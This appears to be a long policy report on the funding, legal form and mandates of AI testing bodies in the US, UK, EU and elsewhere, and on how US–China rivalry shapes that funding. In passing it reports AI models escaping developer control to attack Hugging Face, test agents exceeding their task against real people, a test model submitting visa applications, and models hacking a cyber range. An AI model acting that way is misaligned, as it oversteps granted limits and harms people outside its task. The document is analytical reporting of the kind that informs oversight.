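The House version gave NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the president had requested. He had also asked Congress to end the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a national network of centres that advises small manufacturers, but the House version kept all of its $175 million and included $274.6 million for members' own projects. Both choices fit policy feedback theory, since spending in members' districts fared better than the laboratories. The House did not list the AI centre's funding separately, so any increase for it would have to come out of a shrinking laboratory budget.

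The opening summary of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST as a way "to enhance American competitiveness". The committee makes the same argument for quantum science and weather research, so the argument gives AI testing no special claim to funding.

Neither committee's bill can change the centre's funding until both houses pass the same text and the president signs it. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The previous year's bill was also late, becoming law on 23 January, almost four months into the fiscal year. Not knowing whether it will have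 $10 million or $28 million makes it hard for the centre to promise anyone a job.

### A bill to put the centre into law

The House Science Committee has tried to establish the centre in law. On 25 June 2026 it unanimously approved H.R. 9363, a bill by California Republican Jay Obernolte. Roll Call reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032 and change the name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

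Obernolte thought $20 million was too little for the tasks in his own bill. He offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying it was too early to know how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but wanted to settle the amount later to avoid endangering the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the $100 million, which is close to the Institute for Progress's estimate of $84 million for doing everything the administration has asked.

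As written, the bill would authorize $8 million less for 2027 than the president requested. Appropriators can exceed an authorization, but a low one would give opponents of the increase an argument. A statute would still be worth having because it would make the centre harder to abolish.

As of a hearing on 22 July, the bill had not advanced beyond the committee's vote. Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft that would establish the centre in law and override many state AI laws. Combining these measures could win the support of developers who dislike state regulation, but it would also draw the centre into one of the most contentious disputes in AI policy. If H.R. 9363 does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

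Another House bill ties the centre more closely to rivalry. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* (Lieu, 2026) in April. It would establish the centre "to ensure continued United States leadership" in research and testing, with $10 million for 2027 and a closing date six years after enactment. Leadership is an open-ended goal, but a Congress confident of the American lead could still spend less on it. The bill would also make sharing information with the centre voluntary and bar governments from using that information to regulate the companies that provide it. Developers would therefore have less reason to fear the centre or to care about its findings.

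### Directors and reports in 2026

The centre's leadership became unstable while Congress discussed giving it more money. According to ABC News, a new director took over in April 2026 and lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since served as acting director.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity encouraging developers to give the government, and some operators of critical infrastructure, 30 days of access to advanced models before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order gave the centre's kind of work a larger place in policy, but the administration kept the framework for these reviews confidential. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it, arguing that the government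 should develop such a process openly (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

By August the centre had stopped publishing its safety evaluations of particular AI systems, and members of Congress were asking why. It stopped even though the administration's budget request for 2027 included $5 million for researching and publishing such evaluations. NIST has continued to issue some guidance on how others should test models, including its draft on measuring uplift.

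In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped its control and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Obernolte told the hearing that this showed how urgent the centre's mission was, and Kratsios agreed that the centre could use more resources. Both parties accepted this reason for testing, which had nothing to do with China. OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer might well prefer one federal tester with good technical staff to a collection of state rules. But three months later the centre's allocation was still $10 million.

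### The Super Intelligence Force and the Accord

The centre's third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), came from a government-wide change of terminology. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The next day, NIST edited its AI topic page, now called *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), though the page still links to the agency's AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. Unlike the 2025 renaming, the change to CAISSI did not come with a new list of tasks.

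The rivalry was prominent in the campaign around the new term. On its website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the government says that "America is in a race" that it intends to win. The site highlights three executive orders, on data centres, exports of American technology and AI for science.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal policy on AI. He said its purpose is to ensure that "America continues to lead the World" and to protect Americans' interests (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is one of its three vice chairs.

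Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Members commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside advisers. The report will cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, which the centre already tests for, and the control and accountability of models.

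Michael is to build a system through which AI companies report breaches and other incidents to the government. The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but the meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

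The Force also oversees the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September. Trump has called it "morally binding". The accord's four commitments had no deadlines until the companies agreed to them in December, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

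No deadline applies to the auditors' findings. The companies choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. An audit might still reveal more than the centre can learn, since a company may show a hired auditor training records that it would not give the government. If the arrangement works, Congress could reasonably question paying for public testing as well. The centre would be the obvious replacement if the audits fail, provided it still has people who can do the job.

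### Money, organization and task

The centre's budget has been stable but small. If inflation ran at 3% a year, $10 million in fiscal 2026 bought about 6% less than in 2024, a retained share of about 94%. NASA and missile defence retained far less, but the comparison makes the centre look better than it should, because its budget never had a real peak to fall from. Newer models also take more computing to test, so even a budget that kept pace with prices would pay for less testing each year.

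The centre still formally exists as part of NIST, but its last permanent director has left and its senior officials' reporting lines are moving away from NIST. If the White House absorbed those officials and gave the centre's testing to another body, a future researcher might record the centre as having closed in 2026 or 2027, even if most of its staff had stayed.

The institute's original task has changed most. In 2024 it tested models before release, published its findings and worked with its foreign counterparts on common methods. Testing for dangerous abilities is still an official task, and the administration wants to fund more of it. The centre's main loss is its public role. Companies and foreign governments can no longer look up its findings on how safe a new American model is.

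Funding is therefore the least informative of the three measures. The rivalry justification probably helped the centre survive a change of president that could easily have ended it, since the new administration kept the centre after rejecting the original argument for it. In return, the centre took on a narrower purpose and, since 2026, has produced results that the public cannot see.

### Closer to the White House

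In April 2026, the month the centre's new director lost the job, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to manage the centre jointly. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by the news website The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

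Supporters of the move think, with some reason, that it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. When the government has only 30 days to examine a model, it must decide quickly, and a warning that passes through NIST and the Commerce Department may arrive after the release. Kratsios has also argued publicly for more resources. The Strategic Defense Initiative's office reported directly to the Defense Secretary while its budget grew.

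That precedent also shows the danger, because in 1993 a new Defense Secretary ended the arrangement and cut the programme's budget request in the same month. Critics of the centre's move worry that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. By contrast, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets safety standards. The president must tell Congress the reasons for removing the Pentagon's testing director, but the head of the centre has no legal protection against removal.

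Closeness to the White House cannot bring the centre much money by itself. According to the House Science Committee, Kratsios's office has 33 posts and a budget of about $8 million, which is smaller than the centre's. Any increase would still have to come from Congress, where members were already asking in August why the reports had stopped. Secrecy could therefore weaken the support that a White House sponsor is supposed to win for the centre.

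So far the evidence favours the critics, though not conclusively. The centre had stopped publishing by August, a few months after Kratsios and Cairncross received their invitation, but nobody has shown that they ordered the halt. The vacant directorship could explain it too, since an acting director who also runs NIST may not want to approve a controversial report. The hope of more money rests mostly on a request that the administration was preparing before the White House became involved in running the centre. The fiscal 2028 budget, due early in 2027, will be the first the administration has written since.

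## How the United Kingdom, the European Union and others fund AI testing

The US institute depends on annual appropriations, has no statute of its own, and now has an official purpose based partly on competition with China. Britain budgets for its institute several years ahead and presents it mainly as protection for the public, while the European Union has made overseeing advanced AI models a legal duty. The British and EU records give some idea of whether a different justification or legal form leads to steadier funding.

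### Britain's taskforce becomes a security institute

AISI began as a taskforce, for which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set aside £100 million in 2023. The government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as its chair, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. Hogarth told Transformer that freedom from much of the usual bureaucracy let AISI act like "great startups within government".

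AISI is part of a government department and has no founding statute. When Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, the institute faced two of the risks that Lewis measured in American agencies, the lack of a statute and a change of governing party. The new government kept it and planned to make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. More than two years later, ministers still rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

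On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons development, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. The institute was already testing for several of these dangers, so the new name probably changed the official justification more than the daily work.

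The reasons the government gave for the first grants after the renaming did not depend on China. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million fund for work critical to national security, with up to £200,000 for each project. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department, also expected the fund to raise public confidence, help the economy grow and strengthen British leadership in responsible AI (DSIT, 2025).

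### A flat plan that lasted a year

The £66 million a year that AISI quotes is its allocation for 2025/26. In October 2025 DSIT (2025) planned £60 million for each of the next four years, to "maintain current operations". If prices rise by 2% a year, the last of those budgets would be worth this much of the first:

$$\frac{60/1.02^4}{66} \approx \frac{55.4}{66} \approx 0.84$$

The cash cut accounts for a little more than half of the 16% loss, and inflation for the rest. AISI also estimated that AI models' hacking abilities were doubling every few months, so an institute that only maintained its operations would cover a smaller share of what new models could do each year.

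Seven of the plan's nine budget lines were due to rise in cash terms over its course. The budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science, would grow from £184 million to £400 million. The only other line due to fall was Britain's contribution to EU programmes, partly because a temporary guarantee scheme was closing.

The plan was the department's first multi-year research budget since 2022. In its *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025), CaSE, a British group that campaigns for science funding, welcomed the security the plan gave. But the department called its figures a guide and kept the right to move money away from programmes it judged to be underperforming.

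In October 2026 ministers announced an additional £120 million for AISI, a 50% increase on the £240 million planned for the four years, but gave no timetable (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the money is spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI will have £100 million a year, which by the last year will be worth about £92 million in 2025/26 prices.

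The Treasury said it aimed to keep Britain at the forefront of understanding what AI can do and what risks it brings. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in the Turkish newspaper Hürriyet Daily News, puts the increase in the context of recent security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. The government's aims were also partly competitive. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wanted Britain to lead the world in AI safety and security, and the same package aimed to reduce reliance on foreign technology, though a government can want both without having an adversary.

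Britain's push for faster AI development has not yet crowded out testing. In November 2025 the government set up a Sovereign AI Unit to build up a domestic AI industry and backed it with up to £500 million, according to DSIT, more than twice the amount in AISI's four-year plan. In October 2026 the funding increase was larger for AISI, at £120 million, than for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies and got £60 million more.

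AISI has therefore been funded more generously than the American institute, but not especially steadily. Its planned budget fell by 9% and then rose by perhaps two-thirds after a year of alarming news. Under Downs's attention cycle, funding would rise at such a moment and become harder to secure once the alarm fades. The multi-year settlement may help by committing the money before then.

### What steady capacity produced in 2026

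One of the alarming incidents happened at AISI itself, during a hacking test. AI agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute reported the incident in August, paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed their design. Several teams worked on the changes with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. Most testing resumed around the end of September.

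Under Carpenter and Lewis's theory, a public failure like this is the kind of evidence that leads politicians to close a young agency. But AISI received its largest funding increase about two months later. AISI may have protected its reputation by publishing the incident itself, and the failure also demonstrated the danger AISI exists to study.

The institute's best-known result of the year came from a cyber range, a simulated network where testers watch a model attack. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest one without human help, although it had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

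AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

| Model | Result | Median time (hours) | Median cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 | 429 |
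| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 | 168 |

The models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI had intended, so the results overstate what an ordinary user could do with them. But the models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the range to last a lot longer.

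At those prices, all 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would have cost roughly $2,000. The larger expense was the five months of skilled work spent building the range. AISI could test the model before its public launch, from 10 to 13 November, because the range was ready. An institute that started building only when the model arrived would have finished in April 2027. Continuous funding gave AISI a useful warning, but its hardest test was solved the first time AISI used it on the new models.

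The NCSC responded to these findings by telling organisations to reassess their defences, and the results supported OpenAI's own rating of the two models as "Critical" for cyber risk. The day before AISI published the findings, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked it to release a warning letter from its directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The institute told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

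The British justification has shifted again as a result. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) makes human control of AI the central aim and describes a planned international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. AISI is to publish proposed standards for the compact and offer its expertise to other countries. This gives the institute a diplomatic purpose that would outlast the contest between the United States and China and might benefit from its end. The extra work could take staff away from testing.

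### The European Union's legal duty

The European Commission created its AI Office by its own decision on 24 January 2024, according to OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). The AI Act, which came into force that August, gave the office a firmer basis. The Commission could reorganize the office on its own, but only the European Parliament and the member states' governments together could remove the duties in the Act.

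The European Commission says those duties are meant to keep AI safe and give people and businesses confidence in it. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers that makers of the most advanced models must address, including help with weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

According to Lawfare, the Commission uses its enforcement powers in stages, first asking a developer for documents such as test reports and summaries of training data. If these are not enough, or if a panel of independent scientists warns of a serious risk, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint outside experts. It can demand access to the model through the developer's interface and access to the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can order the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model's availability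 or withdraw it from the European market.

A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Before August 2026, European officials had to rely on developers' offers of access. Anthropic, for example, had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, as Pisonero Hernández reported.

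The Commission has few staff to exercise these powers. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026), in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, reports 71 people in the two units most involved, with about 40 more contract posts expected during 2027. That would bring the total to about 111, well short of the 160 that Pour Demain recommended. The panel of 60 independent scientists also advises the office, but its members do not work there full time.

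The AI Office also started with less money than AISI, with initial funding of €46.5 million according to Transformer, well under half of AISI's £100 million. The office is funded through annual EU budgets, which must stay within a seven-year spending framework. The current framework ends in 2027, so the office will soon have to compete for money in the next one.

The AI Office's duties have grown at the same time. A package of amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), gave the office exclusive oversight of AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. It also postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for those built into regulated products. A statute evidently protects a task's existence better than its timetable or staffing. The Pentagon's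 testing office, which kept its charter but lost three-quarters of its posts, is a more severe example.

### Smaller institutes, and China's association

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that works on software and cybersecurity. Several ministries take part in the institute, whose stated aim is to make AI safe enough for people to adopt. The institute develops test methods and guidance but cannot demand access to a model.

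South Korea placed its AI safety institute in a state research laboratory, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, in November 2024. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides a legal basis for the institute's work. The law covers safety and also promotes the Korean AI industry. The science ministry, not the institute, investigates breaches.

Canada also opened its institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. The institute does much of its research through existing scientific bodies. The fixed five-year sum protects it from annual bargaining, but the whole budget comes up for renewal at once.

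Singapore's AI safety institute is an existing university centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which took on the role in 2024. The government had backed the centre with S$50 million in 2022. Housing the work in a university keeps costs low and means the work has somewhere to continue if the government loses interest, although the centre would still need grants to test new models.

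China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025. It links universities, laboratories and state research institutes and represents China in discussions with foreign institutes. It is not a testing agency and has no power over companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many kinds of AI service to the public. These assessments partly cover political content, so their funding might last for reasons that have little to do with the dangers Western institutes test for.

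### The network of institutes

Testing bodies in different countries can share the work of developing tests through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and, like the British and American institutes, has since dropped "safety" from its name.

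The network mainly compares methods. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, held alongside a large machine learning conference, where members showed each other their evaluation tools and discussed the difficulties of testing AI agents. They also completed their first guide to best practice.

Shared methods make it cheaper to start an institute, but members still need staff and computers to use those methods. When Kenya's researchers wrote tasks for a joint test, other members ran them. If one of the larger institutes lost its funding, the smaller ones would lose part of their capacity and be unable to replace it, because the network has no power to raise money or require members to contribute.

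### Does the justification or the legal form matter more?

| Body | Main justification | Legal basis | Funding period | Annual money | Power to compel access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | Public protection, national security, human control | Part of a department, no statute | Four-year plan, annual approval by Parliament | £60 million planned, before the extra £120 million | No |
| EU: AI Office | Safety and confidence in AI | Commission decision, duties in the AI Act | Annual, within a seven-year framework | €46.5 million in initial funding | Yes, since August 2026 |
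| US: CAISSI | Competition and national security | Office of NIST, no statute | Annual | $10 million | No |
| Japan | Safe adoption | Part of a public agency | Annual | Part of host's budget | No |
| South Korea | Safety and industrial growth | AI Basic Act | Annual | Part of host's budget | Not for the institute |
| Canada | Public safety and trust | Government programme | Five years | C$10 million on average | No |
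| Singapore | Trustworthy AI | University centre | Multi-year grant | Part of S$50 million for the centre | No |
| China's association | International cooperation and safe development | Association of existing bodies | None of its own | Part of members' budgets | No, but regulators have it |

Britain spends about eight times as much on its institute as the United States does, although it relies less on rivalry to justify the spending. This is good evidence that a government can fund testing well without appealing to rivalry. It is weaker evidence that public protection is the better argument for funding, because Britain made the institute a central part of its foreign policy in 2023 and has no company as large as the American developers to lobby against it. Canada makes much the same argument as Britain and spends far less.

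Legal form does not predict funding either. AISI, which has no statutory basis, began with more than twice the AI Office's initial funding, and the Commission still seems to have too few staff for its new duties. A statute does provide a reason to hire. The Commission can justify its 40 new posts by citing work the law requires of it, whereas AISI must persuade ministers that its results are worth having. AISI has done this well so far, partly because it publishes its results.

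The oldest body in the table is little more than three years old, even counting its period as a taskforce, and the rivalry between the United States and China has not faded in that time. The first useful evidence of how durable their funding is will come at ordinary budget deadlines. The EU's next spending framework begins in 2028, Canada's five years of funding end around 2029, and AISI's current plan ends in March 2030. A large cut at one of those points would be easier to interpret if the rivalry were still intense, because a fading rivalry could not then be the cause.

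### Charging developers

All the testing bodies in the table depend mainly on public money. Many other regulators get funding from fees on the industries they oversee. American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992 to help cover the cost of reviewing new medicines. Congress renews the fees every five years, after the agency negotiates with the industry. The law lets the agency collect them only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a set level, which stops lawmakers from replacing public money with fees. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises banks and investment firms, runs on fees from those firms.

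The Commission already charges very large online platforms and search engines for their supervision under the Digital Services Act, up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. The AI Act created no similar fee for AI developers. Copying the formula would not work well, because a fee on net income raises nothing from a company that makes a loss, as many AI developers do. The rules would also need careful drafting. In September 2025 an EU court annulled the fees set for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had adopted its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act.

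Even a very small fee on turnover could raise a significant sum. Lawfare's figure for Alphabet's maximum fine implies that the company's turnover is at least €300 billion. A 0.01% fee on €300 billion would raise €30 million from Alphabet alone, about two-thirds of the AI Office's initial funding.

Fees would suit a programme that could lose its rivalry justification, because the income would depend on the size of the AI industry rather than on how threatening China seemed. But a government needs a law that obliges developers to pay, and the British and American institutes depend on voluntary cooperation. Without such a law, a developer could avoid the fees by declining to be tested. There would also be very few payers. The Food and Drug Administration collects fees from hundreds of companies, so it can risk annoying one of them. An institute that took most of its income from four or five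 developers would be hurt by losing any one of them.

Britain has also accepted up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their models at its new AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government is funding with £100 million. The conflict of interest is limited because the lab will mainly use AI to detect biological threats rather than judge the two companies. The same arrangement would be much riskier for AISI, since two-thirds of its resources would come from companies it tests. Credits are also worth less than cash to a testing institute because it cannot pay its staff with them.

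Using outside auditors could shift some of the cost of testing to developers without putting developers' money into a government budget. It matters who selects the auditor. Under the White House Accord, American companies choose and pay their own. Under the AI Act, the Commission appoints the experts who examine a model on its behalf, which protects their independence but leaves the public to pay. A government could combine the two approaches by choosing the auditor and having the developer pay.

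Even with auditors, governments would need public testers, because someone in government has to judge whether an audit was any good. The Pentagon's testing office shows the risk of keeping too much of the knowledge outside government. Its staff lost their test data for a time when the contract with an outside centre ended.

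## Does the contest with China help or harm funding for AI safety?

Charging developers for tests would require a new law. Advocates who want money sooner have to persuade the legislators who write this year's budgets, and in Washington the easiest argument to make is competition with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, as saying, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

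As a way of paying for safety work, the argument has four premises:

1. Rivalry with another state raises government budgets.
2. Some of the extra money reaches testing and safety research.
3. The rivalry will last.
4. If the rivalry fades, other reasons for the funding will take over.

Rivalry with China helps an advocate who only wants a larger budget next year if it raises budgets and some of the money reaches testers. For the funding to last, the rivalry must also endure, or another reason to spend must replace it.

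### The letter to House appropriators

On 21 April 2026, 26 advocacy groups, universities and companies wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee and of its subcommittee responsible for NIST. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that signed the letter, published it (ARI 2026). The signatories argued that funding AI testing and evaluation was "critically important to maintaining the United States' edge". They noted that Congress had given NIST $55 million for AI the year before, including $10 million for the testing centre, and asked for more without naming a sum.

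The funding request used the rivalry justification carefully. It never mentioned China, and it was tied to the administration's own AI Action Plan, so a Republican appropriator could agree without contradicting the president. It also argued that NIST's measurements would build public trust and protect people from harm, reasons that had nothing to do with a rival. It called NIST "trusted and impartial", a reputation that matters because companies and foreign buyers have to believe its results. A testing centre that mainly publishes unflattering comparisons of Chinese models could lose that reputation.

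### Rivalry raises some budgets

Military AI is the clearest case of rivalry bringing in money. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir and Scale AI, which both sell to the Pentagon, were urging it to spend more to counter China. Scale's chief executive told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. AI also improved a lot in those years, so some of the increase would probably have come anyway.

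Basic science did much worse. The administration that promised to win the AI race also asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research in computing, by 55% for fiscal 2027. ASME's *House Appropriators Advance FY 2027 Research Agency Cuts* reports that House appropriators rejected the deepest cuts but reduced the bill's total by $670 million. Grace Meng, the subcommittee's senior Democrat and a recipient of the April letter, objected to the bill, arguing that science spending helps the economy and improves Americans' lives (AIP's *The week of May 4, 2026* (2026)).

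Rivalry therefore seems to raise budgets for programs that a sponsor can present as helping to win the contest, but to do little for research in general. Congress made a similar choice in 1967, when it protected funding for the Moon landing and cut related science.

### How much reaches the testers

The day after the NIST letter, a second letter to appropriators, also published by ARI (2026), praised the proposed $215 million increase for the bureau that enforces export controls. The testing centre's proposed increase was less than a twelfth as large, although both bodies are in the Commerce Department and both requests are justified by competition with China. The smaller increase would still more than double the centre's budget, and advocates can fairly reply that a small share of a large sum is better than nothing.

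Opponents of safety testing use the same argument. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. According to Transformer, the site included a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but the reason he gave was that it covered models based on their size and cost, without regard to how people used them. In September 2026 President Trump said he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

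Chatham House (2023) warned that a government that sees itself in a race may treat ethical principles as a way to get ahead and drop them when they slow it down. An advocate who defends testing because it helps the country win has no answer if an official shows that skipping a test would help more.

### Narrower tests and more secrecy

Some critics think that funding motivated by rivalry damages the work it pays for. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that racing diverts time and resources from safety research, makes cooperation with China harder and promotes secrecy, which weakens public debate about the risks. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has led developers and safety organizations to accept lower safety thresholds for military AI than engineers have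 long required of other defence systems.

The American centre's record partly fits the criticism, since it took on the job of comparing American and Chinese models in 2025 and had stopped publishing model evaluations by August 2026. The mandate of Britain's AISI also narrowed towards national security and no longer covers bias and free speech, but the institute still publishes detailed results. Treating AI as a security matter therefore seems to narrow testing without necessarily making it secret. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network would help attackers.

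The argument that racing can improve safety deserves more attention than its critics usually give it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in June 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because a country that is well ahead can use some of its lead to make AI safe. *Racing to the precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models when this works.

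Suppose two teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each chooses a level of precaution $s$ between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its system is safe. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the higher total of ability and $1-s$ wins. The leader's ability exceeds the other team's by $\Delta$. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, the other team's safe victory at $1-e$, and a disaster at 0. Here $e$ measures the enmity between the teams.

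If the leader works at precaution level $s$, the trailing team can overtake only by cutting its own precautions below $s-\Delta$. Its victory would then be worth just under $s-\Delta$, because that is how likely its system would be to be safe. Letting the leader win is worth $s(1-e)$. Overtaking does not pay as long as

$$s-\Delta \le s(1-e), \quad\text{that is,}\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a precaution level of 0.6. If enmity doubles to 1, that level falls to 0.3, and the leader would need to double its lead to get back to 0.6.

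In this model, Aschenbrenner is right that a lead makes more safety possible, and the critics are right that hostility reduces that benefit. Export controls might increase the lead. A funding campaign that presents the other country as an enemy raises hostility ($e$), though one letter to appropriators must have a tiny effect compared with a trade war. The paper also concludes that danger grows as teams learn more about each other, which is awkward for a centre whose job includes measuring the gap between American and Chinese models. But the model leaves out governments, so it cannot show what happens when a law sets a minimum level of precaution for everyone.

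Aschenbrenner assumed that the United States would want to use part of a lead over China for safety work. Rendall and colleagues' strongest reply is that the Trump administration shows little sign of wanting to.

### Is China racing?

Research on describing AI development as a race began before large language models. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) separated the risks of an actual race from those of the race narrative. They warned that a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and increase the risk of conflict, and they looked for ways of describing AI that would promote cooperation.

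*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the story of a US–China race for dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He thinks the real race is mostly between American companies, and that many of those promoting the story stand to gain from investment or lighter regulation.

China's plans and spending partly support this. Transformer reports that the Chinese government has not tried to concentrate the country's computing power in a single effort, which a state-led project on the American model would need. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised around $2 billion, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. Transformer's article is not independent confirmation, because it draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have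 all said they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as skilled people, and a government that starts late can catch up.

A cynical advocate could answer that funding depends on what Congress believes about China, whether or not the belief is true. There is some historical support for this. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and the United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles even though satellite photographs had shown by the autumn of 1961 that it was well ahead. However, the air force and its contractors backed those missiles, whereas an AI testing centre would have few defenders if officials decided that the threat was exaggerated.

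### What winning would mean

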